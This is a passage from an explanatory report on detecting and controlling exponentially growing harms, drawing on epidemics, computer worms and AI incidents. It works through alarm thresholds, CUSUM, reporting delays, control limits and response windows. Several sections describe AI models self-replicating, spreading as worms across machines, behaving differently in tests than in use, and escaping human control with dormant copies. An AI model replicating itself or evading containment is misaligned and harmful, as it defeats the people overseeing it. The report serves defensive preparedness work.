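The step is the more plausible description, because people who already knew about the tool could have kept making images at the same pace even if someone had deleted half of the existing ones. However, this argument is based on the mechanism, and without the hourly counts it is weak evidence about the actual curve.

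### Growth in capability is not growth in harm

The best-known exponential trend in AI is in model capabilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that time horizons on its largely software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold per year.

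Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that time horizons were doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Its examples were three of the company's models, with time horizons of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Those figures imply a doubling time of 2.7 months in the first year and four months in the second, which would be a slowdown. Three models from one company are too few to show whether growth is speeding up.

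A longer time horizon does not mean proportionally more harm. The Grok surge depended on many people having a tool that would comply with their image requests. Each request took seconds, so the surge required no long tasks.

Harm can increase suddenly even when capability improves gradually. Suppose a worm must complete ten steps to reach a new machine, and each step succeeds independently of the others. If it succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time, it completes all ten in only 11 per cent of attempts. At 90 per cent per step, that rises to 35 per cent. If each copy can make five attempts before someone removes it, R, the average number of new machines each copy infects, rises from about 0.5 to 1.7. The first worm would infect about two machines in total and die out, while the improved one would spread until something stopped it.

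Tests of AI self-replication give a rough example of late visibility. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models with RepliBench, a set of tasks covering the abilities a model would need to replicate. They found no credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the components. In 2026, Guan and colleagues and Palisade got complete replication chains to work. The tests differ too much to plot on one curve, but someone counting only complete replications would have seen none in the RepliBench results and quite a lot in the later tests.

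Once a harm starts to spread, it can grow far faster than AI capability. A harm that doubles daily goes from one case to a million in 20 days. In that time, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months (about 110 days) would grow by about 13 per cent. Capability therefore barely changes during a fast outbreak. Over several months it grows noticeably, and better models could shorten the doubling time of a worm that was still spreading. Guan and colleagues' worm takes five days to reach half the network, and they expect that time to shrink as models and chips improve.

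Harm can also grow more slowly than capability, or fall. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before a worm arrives, and an attacker still needs a reason to attack. METR's time horizon measures neither defense nor motive, so a forecaster who extends its trend to predict harm is assuming that harm grows at the same rate as capability.

### The cases compared

| Case | Mechanism | Growth | Limiting factor | Strength of evidence |
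|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI worm on 33 machines (Guan and colleagues) | Infected machines attack others | Observed: linear, then slowing; 20.4 machines in seven days | Network size, difficult targets, possibly shared computing power | Good that copies make copies; none for a doubling time |
| Small models on cheap devices (Zhou and Freeman) | Each device sets up a model on the next | Assumed: doubling in days | Slow hardware, skill of small models, number of open devices | Weak; no small model completed the whole process |
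| Chains of AI copies (Palisade) | A copy breaks into another computer and installs a further copy | Not measured; 6 to 33 per cent success per attempt for Qwen models | Attempts per copy, monitoring, file size | Fair for single copies; weak for an outbreak |
| Grok images | People use a tool, and some may imitate others | Observed: peak of about 6,700 an hour; probably a step and a plateau | Number of willing users, access to the tool | Good for the scale; weak for the shape |
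| AI time horizons (METR) | Developers build better models | Observed: doubling about every 3.6 months | Not established | Good for capability on software tasks; weak as a guide to harm |

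## When growth can first be told from noise

The *detection threshold* is the size at which a given monitoring system can first distinguish a growing harm from the background. It depends on the harm as well as the system. For example, the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) reported that common cold viruses are harder to find in sewage than the virus that causes COVID-19. One system can also detect the same harm earlier than another.

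### Data, alarm and understanding

Evidence of a harm can exist for some time before it sets off an alarm, and even then people can take time to understand what the alarm means. SecureBio Detection, an American project formerly called the Observatory, looks for dangerous viruses by reading the genetic material in sewage. The network's fastest time from collecting a sample to notifying health officials is seven days (SecureBio, 2026). That sample, collected on 9 March 2026, contained measles, and officials heard about it on 16 March.

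An alarm can also be correct without indicating a danger. In November 2025 the project found mumps downstream from an international airport. The genome exactly matched a vaccine strain that other countries use but the United States does not, so the virus probably came from a recently vaccinated traveller.

Working out what a flagged sequence means takes skilled people, who are always scarce. By July 2025, a separate search for signs of genetic engineering had flagged 413 groups of sequences for human review. Most were false positives. Another 43 were engineered but harmless, and most of those came from contamination in a partner laboratory. SecureBio now uses AI models to handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80 per cent.

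### A worked alarm

Suppose a security centre receives about 100 reports of suspicious activity a day, all of them harmless. The number typically varies by about 10 (its standard deviation), so the centre sets an alarm at 130, three standard deviations above the average. Then a new harm appears. It causes one report a day at first, and that number doubles every three days.

To set off the alarm, the harm must add 30 reports a day. That takes log2(30), or about 4.9, doublings, which is about 15 days. Random variation can shift the date a little. On day 12, when the harm adds 16 reports, the alarm has about a one-in-ten chance of going off. By day 18, when the harm adds 64, the alarm is almost certain to have gone off.

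A monitor ten times as sensitive would need only three extra reports. The harm reaches that level after 4.8 days, so the alarm goes off about 10 days sooner. Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings from any starting size, so tenfold sensitivity always gains 3.3 doubling times. If the harm doubled every hour, the gain would be only 3.3 hours.

Tenfold sensitivity is also hard to achieve. If the centre collected ten times as many reports of every kind, it would receive 1,000 harmless ones a day. Random variation grows with the square root of the count, so it would rise to about 32, and the alarm would have to be set at 1,095. Harmful reports would now start at ten a day and take almost ten days to reach the 95 a day needed to trigger it, so the alarm would sound only five days earlier. To gain ten days by filtering, the centre would have to discard 99 per cent of the harmless reports without losing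 any harmful ones.

Lowering the alarm level is the easier option, but it causes more false alarms. If the daily counts follow a bell curve, harmless reports alone will exceed 130 on about one day in 740, or roughly once every two years. A centre that watches 1,000 separate streams of reports will therefore get one or two false alarms a day on average.

| Alarm level | False alarms from one stream | False alarms from 1,000 streams | Day on which the harm reaches the level |
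|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | one in 44 days | 23 a day | 13 |
| 130 | one in 2 years | 1.35 a day | 14.7 |
| 140 | one in 86 years | one a month | 16 |
| 147 | one in 2,000 years | one in 2 years | 16.7 |

Raising the level from 130 to 147 makes false alarms about a thousand times rarer and delays detection by only two days, because a harm that keeps doubling soon covers the difference. In those two days, though, the harm grows by more than half. The figures at the bottom of the table are also too optimistic, because real counts rarely follow a bell curve that far from the average. A holiday or a faulty software update could easily add 50 reports in a day.

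### Reporting delay

So far, the example has assumed that reports arrive on the day of the events they describe. If they arrive after a delay D, the true size of the harm is

2^(D/T) × the reported size

With a delay of six days and a doubling time of two days, the harm is eight times as large as in the latest figures.

European countries faced roughly this problem in March 2020. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimates that confirmed cases doubled about every three days before governments imposed restrictions. People typically developed symptoms about five days after infection, and in Britain, where most people got a test only if they went to hospital, it took about five more days to get there. In nearly all the data the paper examined, the two steps together took at least nine days, which is three doublings. Early estimates from China had put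 the doubling time at six or seven days. Anyone who relied on those would have thought that infections grew less than threefold during the delay, when they grew eightfold.

A constant delay does not distort the doubling time, and neither does constant under-reporting. If a country finds one case in ten throughout an outbreak, its count still doubles whenever the real number does. But if the country expands its testing during the outbreak, growth will look faster than it is, and if its laboratories fall behind, growth will look slower.

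Shortening the delay can be as valuable as improving the sensor. SecureBio's seven-day delay would hide a fivefold increase in a virus that doubles every three days. SecureBio thinks it could eventually cut the delay to three days, which would hide only a doubling. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* describes a simulated epidemic in which cutting the measurement delay from 14 days to two reduced total cases by 80 per cent. Part of the reduction occurred because governments with fresher data could adjust restrictions more aggressively.

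### Running totals

The alarm at 130 considers each day separately, so it ignores a week of counts that are all slightly too high. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", that makes use of them. Suppose the centre wants to detect a lasting rise from 100 to 110 reports a day. Every day, it takes the number of reports, subtracts 105 (the midpoint), and adds the result to a running total:

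new total = old total + reports − 105

If the total falls below zero, the centre resets it to zero. Counts of 112, 109, 118 and 111 raise it from zero to 30 in four days, though none of them would look unusual alone.

The user still has to choose how high the total must get before the alarm goes off. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proposed simple rules for this kind of problem. One of them, described in *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), sets the limit at the natural logarithm of the average time between false alarms that the user will accept. The limit is on a scale that measures how strongly the counts favour a rise over no rise. For an average of one false alarm in 740 days, the limit is 6.6. One unit on the scale equals 10 reports in this example, so the alarm goes off when the total reaches 66.

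CUSUM then detects the rise to 110 after about 13 days, while the plain alarm at 130 would take 44 days on average. No method could do much better. Lorden showed that, in the worst case, the shortest possible delay is approximately

log(time between false alarms) / evidence gained per day

and Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM achieves the optimum, as *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) recounts. Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 4.6 days to the delay in this example.

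But CUSUM hardly helps against the harm that doubles every three days. If every count equals its average, the running total stays at zero for the first week, then reaches 43 on day 13, 64 on day 14 and 91 on day 15. It therefore passes the limit of 66 on day 15, the same day the plain alarm goes off. A slightly lower limit would raise the alarm about a day earlier. CUSUM is best at finding small, lasting changes, but this harm is tiny for two weeks and then large enough to stand out in a single day's count.

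### Testing the growth rate

Another approach applies a running total to the growth rate instead of the number of cases. Braca, Gaglione and colleagues (2020), in *Decision Support for the Quickest Detection of Critical COVID-19 Phases*, did this with data from 14 countries. They smoothed the daily case counts, divided each day's figure by the previous day's, and accumulated evidence that the ratio had risen above 1.

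With the test set to give one false alarm in 27 years, the average delay in detecting the second wave of 2020 ranged from about three days in the Netherlands to just under 20 in Spain. Cases grew by 1 to 6 per cent a day, and even 20 days at 6 per cent would only have roughly tripled them, so the test detected the wave early. In Italy it would have raised the alarm around 18 July, more than three months before the government took severe measures.

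The results somewhat overstate how well the method would have worked during the wave, because Braca and colleagues analysed it afterwards. Their smoothing used counts from later days, which a health ministry would not have had at the time. The false-alarm rate also comes from a statistical model, because there were not 27 years of COVID-19 data to check it against.

Faster growth is easier to detect. In the ideal case, where the analyst knows the growth rate in advance, the detection delay is inversely proportional to the square of that rate. By the formula that Braca and colleagues use, an outbreak growing by 6 per cent a day would take less than a day to detect, and one growing by 1 per cent a day would take about 29 days. When detected, the slower outbreak would have grown by a third and the faster one by about 5 per cent. Slow growth leaves more time to respond, but the outbreak can also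 grow more before anyone is sure of it.

### Early warning of computer worms

Computer worms can double much faster than epidemics. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Later that year, *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2003) proposed a way to recognise such a worm by "detecting the trend, not the rate" of suspicious traffic.

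The monitors watch about a million unused internet addresses. Nobody has a good reason to contact an unused address, but a worm that picks its targets at random will do so constantly. If traffic exceeds twice its usual level for three intervals in a row, the system starts estimating the traffic's growth rate. It uses a Kalman filter, which predicts each measurement and then corrects its estimate based on how far off the prediction was. During a worm's early growth, traffic rises by a fairly constant percentage per interval, so the estimate settles at a positive value. If something else caused the surge, the estimate keeps jumping around or settles near zero.

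Zou and colleagues tested the method in simulations of Slammer and of Code Red, a worm from 2001. For Code Red, they assumed 360,000 vulnerable computers, ten of them infected at the start. Traffic met the condition for starting the filter after 128 minutes, and the estimate settled between minutes 199 and 223, when the worm had infected 1 to 2 per cent of the vulnerable computers, or 3,600 to 7,200 machines. For Slammer, the estimate settled after 45 seconds, when about 1 per cent of 100,000 computers were infected.

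The growth test is slower than a simple threshold, but it lets operators tell a worm from a harmless burst of traffic. Under the simulation's settings, Code Red's traffic would reach twice the usual level when the worm had infected about 340 machines, or 0.1 per cent of the vulnerable ones. Reaching the 1 or 2 per cent at which the growth test works takes another three to four doublings. Operators would do well to start preparing when traffic crosses the threshold and use the growth estimate as confirmation.

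These figures may be optimistic for a real network. Zou and colleagues based the background noise for Code Red on one network's records, and assumed the same noise for Slammer because they had no Slammer data. The right measurement interval also depends on the worm's speed, which nobody knows beforehand. Zou and colleagues used one minute for Code Red and one second for Slammer, and suggested running several estimators with different intervals at once.

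### Searching sewage for anything that grows

Most tests for a virus require knowing which virus to look for. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposes a way to find unknown viruses by their growth. Laboratories would regularly read all the genetic material in sewage and river water and break it into short sequences, typically 30 to 40 letters long. A computer would count how often each sequence appears and look for ones that become exponentially more common. Sequences from the same virus should increase together, so analysts could assemble them and identify the virus. Laboratories everywhere could then test for it directly.

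By April 2025, the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) had a prototype program. In July it reported a test on 84 billion pairs of genetic fragments from one city. The program found growing sequences and organisms, but so many short sequences were growing exponentially that the team could not assemble them all. The team shifted its effort to methods it expected to have ready sooner. The July update does not report how far anything had spread when the program found it, so nobody can yet compare the method with the worm detector.

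This problem is similar to the security centre's with 1,000 streams, but much larger. If a program tested a billion sequences and each had a one-in-740 chance of a false alarm, it would raise more than a million false alarms each time it ran. A stricter statistical test would remove many of these, but it would still flag harmless organisms that really are growing, such as bacteria that multiply in warm weather.

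The American wastewater network that SecureBio helps run covered twenty cities by the end of October 2025. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* lists known pathogens and signs of genetic engineering among the things SecureBio looks for in the data, but it does not list growth.

The search for known viruses can be extremely sensitive. The network has detected measles 21 times, once from a single case in an area of more than a million people, but SecureBio says it does not know how many cases the network missed.

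SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes a more systematic measure, the share of genetic fragments that come from a virus when 1 per cent of people have it. Suppose that share is one in ten million. A sample of a billion fragments would then contain about 100 from the virus. If only 0.01 per cent of people had it, the sample would contain about one. One fragment may be enough to recognise a known virus, but analysts need several fragments in each of several samples to see growth. A search for growth will therefore usually find a virus later than a test designed for it, but it can find viruses for which no test exists.

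### Who can see an AI harm

Useful data about an AI harm are likely to be spread across several organisations. If a worm sends requests to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can record all of them. The worm in Guan and colleagues' experiment usually made hundreds of model calls for each machine, so the developer might see suspicious requests increase from day to day. But the developer would also receive similar requests from legitimate security testers, and might not know which attacks had succeeded.

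A cloud provider can usually see how hard its machines are working and how much data they send, but not what the customer's programs are for. It might notice, for example, that a customer's GPUs had suddenly started running all night. A victim can examine its own machines in detail, but an infected computer looks the same whether the worm has reached ten companies or ten thousand. Governments may see little of this until others report it, and by then the figures are older.

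Combining reports can reveal growth that no single organisation could detect. Suppose the security centre's 100 daily reports come from 100 companies, one from each on average. On day 15 the harm adds 32 reports, or about one for every three companies. No company would find that unusual, but the centre's total would exceed 130.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) find that detecting an AI system that has escaped human control relies on developers' tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Outsiders do little checking. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use, and experts do not agree on the best warning signs. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments improve information sharing and keep track of computing resources. Sharing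 would help most if it included raw counts, because a developer that reports only confirmed incidents leaves out the small numbers in which growth would first appear.

### Hidden harms and private models

A harm that leaves fewer traces has to grow larger before it can be detected. If the harm in the worked example produced a tenth as many reports at any given size, it would have to grow ten times as large to set off the alarm, which would take ten more days. An attacker might also slow the harm's growth to make it less noticeable. With a tenth of the reports and a doubling time of nine days instead of three, the alarm would go off after about 74 days. Defenders would have much longer to find the harm some other way, but if they didn't, it would still be ten times as large when the alarm went off.

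Growth is harder to detect when concealment improves over time. If a harm doubles every three days while the share of cases that anyone notices halves every three days, the number of reports stays constant, and no statistical method can find the growth from those reports. Investigators would need another source of data, such as a thorough inspection of randomly chosen machines.

Some harms are invisible to a particular monitor only at first. Zou and colleagues also simulated a worm that began with a list of 1,000 vulnerable computers. While it worked through the list, it would contact no unused addresses, so the monitors would record nothing. Once it switched to random targets, the system detected it when 1 to 2 per cent of vulnerable computers were infected, as before.

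If people run a model on their own machines, the developer has no record of what they ask it. Somani and colleagues describe this as a problem with open models, which people can use and modify with little oversight. The Qwen models in Palisade's tests and the model behind Guan and colleagues' worm can all run on private machines. Better analysis of the developer's logs cannot help, because the logs don't contain the relevant requests.

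Victims and network operators could still find traces, such as unexplained logins or large file transfers. A company with a security team might notice them, but few people monitor a TV box or a smart oven. If a worm spread mainly through such devices, the first sign might be a slow internet connection or an attack on someone else. The detection threshold would then be the size at which the worm started to cause such problems.

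## When growth can still be reversed

Once a harm has been spotted, whether responders can still make it shrink depends on how fast it is growing, how large it has become and what kind of response they have. The *control limit* is the size beyond which the available response can no longer make the harm shrink. Some responses have no control limit, while others have one so low that a fast-growing harm passes it before anyone raises the alarm.

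### Slowing, shrinking and repairing

People mean different things when they say an outbreak is under control. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, give three examples. Australia and New Zealand tried to eliminate COVID-19 within their borders. The British government aimed only to stop the mpox epidemic growing in 2022 and 2023, because elimination seemed impossible in that time. Many countries used lockdowns only to keep the number of severe COVID-19 cases low enough for their hospitals to cope. The same outbreak can be controllable by one of these standards and uncontrollable by another.

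For a self-amplifying harm, the most useful standard is whether responders can make it shrink and keep it shrinking. That requires the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases each case causes, to stay below 1. Suppose that 100 machines are infected and that R is 3 without any response. Ten generations later, 5.9 million machines would be newly infected. If defenders block half of all new infections, R falls to 1.5 and the tenth generation contains about 5,800 machines, which is far fewer, but the harm is still growing. If they block 70 per cent, R falls to 0.9 and the tenth generation contains 35.

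The share they need to block is 1 − 1/R, or two-thirds in this example. According to *Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026), measures that fall short of the threshold "merely slow, rather than halt, exponential growth". Blocking 66 per cent of infections looks much the same as blocking 68 per cent for the first few generations, but the first leaves R at 1.02, so infections keep growing, and the second leaves it at 0.96, so they decline.

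Repairing the damage is separate from stopping the growth. Removing a worm from a computer does not bring back stolen files, and restricting an image generator does not delete the images people have already made. Repair slows the growth only if it also stops existing cases from causing new ones.

### Removing a share or removing a number

Suppose that responders remove cases at a constant rate, s, so that the number removed each day is always the same share of the total. The number of cases then changes at the rate

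N′ = rN − sN = (r − s) × N

and the harm shrinks whenever s is greater than r. The size of the harm makes no difference, so a measure that works against 100 cases also works against a million. Put another way, removal on its own must halve the number of cases in less time than growth doubles it. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, set out this comparison in general form, with the speed of the response and the speed of the epidemic measured on the same scale.

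Removing cases gets harder as generations get shorter, because the cases have to be removed faster to stop the growth. The share of new infections that has to be blocked doesn't depend on generation length. If R is 2, blocking half of them stops the growth whether a generation takes an hour or a month.

Most teams of people cannot remove a constant share. They can clean a certain number of machines a day, or interview a certain number of patients, however many are waiting. If that number is c, then

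N′ = rN − c

The harm neither grows nor shrinks when rN equals c, so the control limit is

N = c / r, or about 1.44 × c × T

If cases double every three days, the growth rate r is 0.231 per day, and the limit for a team that removes 500 cases a day is about 2,160 cases. The team can reduce the number of cases only while it is below this limit, because above it more than 500 new cases appear each day.

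The gap between the number of cases and the limit now doubles every three days. If the team starts work when there are 2,000 cases, it removes the last of them after about 11 days. If it starts at 2,300, there are about 141,000 cases a month later. The team may not realise at first that it is losing, because at 2,300 cases about 531 new ones appear each day and it removes 500, so the total rises by little more than 1 per cent a day.

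Halving the doubling time halves the limit, because a harm of any given size then produces new cases twice as fast.

| Doubling time | Control limit with 500 removals a day | Control limit with 5,000 removals a day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 4,330 | 43,300 |
| 3 days | 2,160 | 21,600 |
| 1.5 days | 1,080 | 10,800 |
| 1 day | 721 | 7,210 |
| 1 hour | 30 | 301 |

The table assumes that the team works around the clock and that growth is exponential. If a harm instead adds a constant number of cases a day, as the AI worm in Guan and colleagues' experiment roughly did at first, a team that removes more cases a day than the harm adds will eventually remove them all, however many there are.

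Slowing a harm's growth can bring it back within the limit. At 3,000 cases and a doubling time of three days, the team of 500 is falling behind. If some other measure lengthens the doubling time to six days, the limit rises to 4,330 and the same team can clear all the cases.

Hiring enough people to increase capacity tenfold delays the point when it runs out by only 3.3 doubling times. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* simulated contact tracers who had to stay in touch with everyone they had told to isolate. A service that could follow 800 people reached capacity after 13.9 days on average, and one that could follow 8,000 reached it after 22.5 days.

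More realistic models also have a tipping point. In *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021) modelled COVID-19 in a country the size of Germany, where each undetected case caused 1.8 others. Tracing two-thirds of contacts contained the virus, while tracing one-third only slowed it. They then added 4,000 infections, most of them within a week, to imitate holidaymakers coming home. Health offices contained this wave when they could handle 718 newly detected cases a day. When they could handle only 470, they fell behind, and the epidemic accelerated because nobody was tracing the contacts of the extra cases.

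Steep growth can begin long after its cause. In another run, Contreras and colleagues raised the number of infections per undetected case from 1.8 to 2. Cases rose slowly for about 100 days, until they exceeded the tracing capacity, and then rose steeply. *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing* models a similar sudden change. Testing and tracing suppressed a virus whose R was 2.3 before any response. When R started at 2.7, they reduced it to slightly above 1, but once the tests ran out, the virus went on to infect about half the population.

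### Spread before symptoms

Responders can only remove the cases they find. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) asked when isolating sick people is enough to stop an epidemic. They used R0, the reproduction number at the start, before anyone is immune or takes precautions. They also used θ (theta), the share of infections that people cause before they have symptoms or without ever having any.

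If every patient goes into perfect isolation as soon as symptoms appear, only the infections from before that moment remain. The reproduction number becomes R0 × θ, so isolation works if

θ < 1 / R0

Isolating patients can control a disease with an R0 of 5 only if less than a fifth of its spread happens without symptoms. If isolation is not enough, health workers can trace the people each patient has met and quarantine them before they fall ill. Fraser and colleagues compared four diseases.

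| Disease | R0 | θ | Highest R0 × θ | What would control it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong | below 11% | 0.44 | Isolation alone |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | below 20% | 2 | Isolation and contact tracing |
| Pandemic influenza | below 21 | 30 to 50% | 10.5 | Very hard to control, even with both measures 90% effective |
| HIV | up to about 5 | above 80% | 5 | Neither measure would have done much early on |

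HIV spreads less readily than smallpox by these estimates, yet it is much harder to control because people pass it on for years before they look ill. The influenza figure is less certain because its upper limit for R0 comes from one outbreak at a boys' boarding school. At an R0 of 2, perfect isolation might be barely enough to control influenza.

Perfect isolation is a generous assumption. If isolation prevents only a fraction ε of the infections that people with symptoms would cause, the reproduction number is R0 × (1 − ε + εθ). For SARS at the upper estimates, this is 0.8 when isolation is 90 per cent effective and 1.33 when it is 75 per cent effective, so a moderate drop in effectiveness would have let the epidemic grow. Delays also raise the reproduction number, because infections that happen while a patient waits for a hospital bed count towards θ. In Hong Kong, SARS patients waited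 two days or more before going to hospital, though the delays became shorter during the outbreak.

θ can also change without any change in the virus. According to *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases*, as a country gets better at isolating people with symptoms, a larger share of the remaining infections comes from people without symptoms. A high θ in the middle of an outbreak may therefore mean that isolation is working.

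For a computer worm, the counterpart of θ is the share of new infections that a machine causes before anyone could notice and disconnect it. If each infected machine infects three others on average, defenders must usually disconnect a machine before it infects any others. A company that watches its servers closely might manage that. For a smart oven that nobody monitors, θ is close to 100 per cent, so a good clean-up team would make little difference. Guan and colleagues could not measure θ for their AI worm because the test network had no active defences.

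### How fast and how widely

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues worked out what it would take to contain a worm across the whole internet. They simulated the Code Red worm, with each infected computer trying ten random addresses a second. They called a defence completely effective if it kept the worm to 1 per cent of the vulnerable computers for 24 hours in at least 95 per cent of runs.

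One defence was a blacklist. Whenever the system detected an infected computer, every other computer stopped accepting traffic from it. This worked if the system reacted within 20 minutes. With 360,000 vulnerable computers among 4.3 billion possible addresses, an infected computer needs about 20 minutes on average to find a new victim. If the others cut it off sooner, it infects fewer than one other computer on average, so the reproduction number is below one.

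The other defence was a filter that recognised the worm's code. It had up to two hours to react, six times as long as the blacklist. One description of the worm was enough to block every copy, whereas the blacklist needed a new entry for each infected computer.

This advantage depends on all the copies looking alike. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm changed its form on every machine, the filter could need a separate description for each copy and would then be no better than the blacklist. An AI worm that writes a new attack for every target might have the same effect. Defenders would then have to find something the copies still share, such as the AI model they use.

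Faster worms leave far less time. At 1,000 attempts a second, even the filter had to react within about two minutes. Moore and colleagues also considered limiting how often each computer may contact new ones, which could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, though its growth would still be exponential.

All these results assume that every computer takes part. When Moore and colleagues put filters only at the edges of customer networks, covering 75 per cent of the networks, Code Red infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable computers within a day, despite a two-hour reaction time. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept the infected share below 5 per cent. Filtering there worked better because large providers carry other networks' traffic, so a few of them can block nearly all routes between computers.

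The internet has changed since 2003, so the exact times no longer apply. But the simulations still show that a response can fail because it is slow, must deal with each case separately, or leaves too many routes open.

### One service or many owners

An AI harm is easiest to stop when it depends on one company's service. The company can withdraw the model, disable a feature or close the accounts involved, and this affects every user at once. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives a minor example from February 2024, when Google paused its Gemini model's ability to generate images of people after problems with the results. xAI could likewise have switched off image generation in Grok, whether people were making 60 images an hour or 6,000.

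A central switch of this kind removes nearly all the harm at once, so it has no control limit. It could even work against a worm if every copy had to query a model on the developer's servers. Infected machines would stay infected, but the copies could no longer work out how to attack new ones.

The switch has weaknesses. The worm's operator could open new accounts or move to another provider, and the developer must first work out which requests come from the worm. The company must also be willing to use the switch, even though shutting down a whole service would cut off many innocent customers, including hospitals or banks.

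If the copies run on computers that belong to many people, nobody can shut them all down alone, so each owner would have to act. Withdrawing a downloadable model such as Qwen does not delete the copies that people already have. Cloud companies can shut down the machines they rent out, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but they cannot shut down a stranger's TV box.

Owners tend to be slow to fix their computers. Moore and colleagues report that it took 16 days for the weakness that Code Red exploited to be fixed on most computers, and thousands were still vulnerable after six weeks. If half of all owners cleaned their machines within 16 days, and half of the rest in the next 16, that would reverse only a harm that took longer than 16 days to double, whereas Code Red doubled about every 14 minutes in the simulation.

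### Plans for an AI emergency

Plans for stopping an AI system that has escaped human control are new and mostly theoretical. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the work into containment, neutralisation and recovery. Containment stops the system from operating freely by cutting off resources such as computing power or network connections. Neutralisation removes what is left of it, and recovery repairs the damage, including any the response caused.

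Neutralisation matters because containment may push R below 1 only while it lasts. Suppose a harm doubles every day and containment reduces it from a million cases to 1,000. If the authorities then restore the network and nothing else has changed, cases return to a million in ten days. Guan and colleagues saw this on a small scale when the one copy they had failed to stop set off a second surge. Gruetzemacher expects a hostile AI system to make the problem worse by leaving dormant copies on consumer devices.

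He proposes automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash, for accidents such as several AI systems driving one another out of control. These breakers are quick to trigger and easy to reset. Against a hostile system, he recommends that officials take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The mildest step would isolate a single data centre. The next would shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network, and the last would cut off electricity, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

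Gruetzemacher suggests that officials should take a given step only once an incident has done roughly as much damage as the step would cause. This is sensible for a harm that has stopped growing. If the harm is still doubling, officials also have to count the damage to come, or they will wait until the harm is much harder to reverse.

Few of these measures have had a real test against AI. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a usable plan would need much more work, and his framework leaves out detection and international coordination. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system takes control of significant resources before anyone notices. They call for more research on containment methods. Zhang and colleagues focus on prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes.

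Researchers have begun to rehearse the decisions on governments' behalf. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such an exercise can show whether officials would agree on a response, but not whether the response would bring R below 1.

### When detection and control come apart

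Detecting a harm early does not always make it controllable. In Moore and colleagues' simulations of computer worms, the defenders had filters at the 100 largest internet providers, which covered about 99 per cent of the routes between vulnerable computers, and they reacted in less than a second. A worm that made 100 attempts a second still infected at least 18 per cent of the vulnerable computers within a day. It spread through the few routes the defenders could not block, so they needed to close those routes rather than detect the worm sooner.

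An outbreak detected late can sometimes still be controlled. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* reviews outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War. When doctors did not recognise smallpox in a hospital at first, R was high, but health workers ended the outbreak quickly once they knew what it was. Unrecognised outbreaks in the community had a low R but lasted for several generations. The review suggests that health workers struggled to find and vaccinate everyone involved in these outbreaks, which is easier inside a hospital. Early detection still made outbreaks smaller and shorter in both settings.

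An AI worm that depended on one company's model could behave like the hospital outbreaks. Suppose it doubles every day and nobody notices until it is on a million machines. If the company can cut off every copy's access, and the copies have no substitute model, growth ends that day. If each copy can instead use a model on a captured machine, responders would have to clean about 693,000 machines a day just to stop the total from rising.

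Even if the company used its switch to stop the growth, a million machines would still be infected. A team that cleaned 500 a day would need almost five and a half years to clean them all, but it would eventually finish because the number of infected machines would no longer be growing.

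## How much time lies between detection and loss of control

A team that can remove only a limited number of cases a day must start work before the harm passes the team's control limit. The *response delay*, L, is the time from detection until countermeasures take effect. It includes the time people need to confirm the alarm, agree on what to do and get staff and tools in place. The *response window* is the time from detection to the control limit, minus the response delay. If the window is three days, officials can wait three days after detection before starting the response and still reverse the growth. If the window is negative, they will be too late even if they start immediately.

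### The formula and three cases

A harm that grows from a detection threshold D to a control limit C doubles log2(C/D) times on the way, and each doubling takes T. That gives

response window = T × log2(C / D) − L

Suppose a monitoring system detects a harm at 200 cases. The team needs seven days to start removing cases and can then remove 500 a day, so its control limit is 1.44 × 500 × T cases, where T is the doubling time in days.

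| Doubling time | Control limit | Doublings from 200 cases to the limit | Time to the limit | Response window | Cases when the team starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21,640 | 6.8 | 203 days | 196 days | 235 |
| 3 days | 2,160 | 3.4 | 10.3 days | 3.3 days | 1,008 |
| 1 day | 721 | 1.9 | 1.9 days | −5.1 days | 25,600 |

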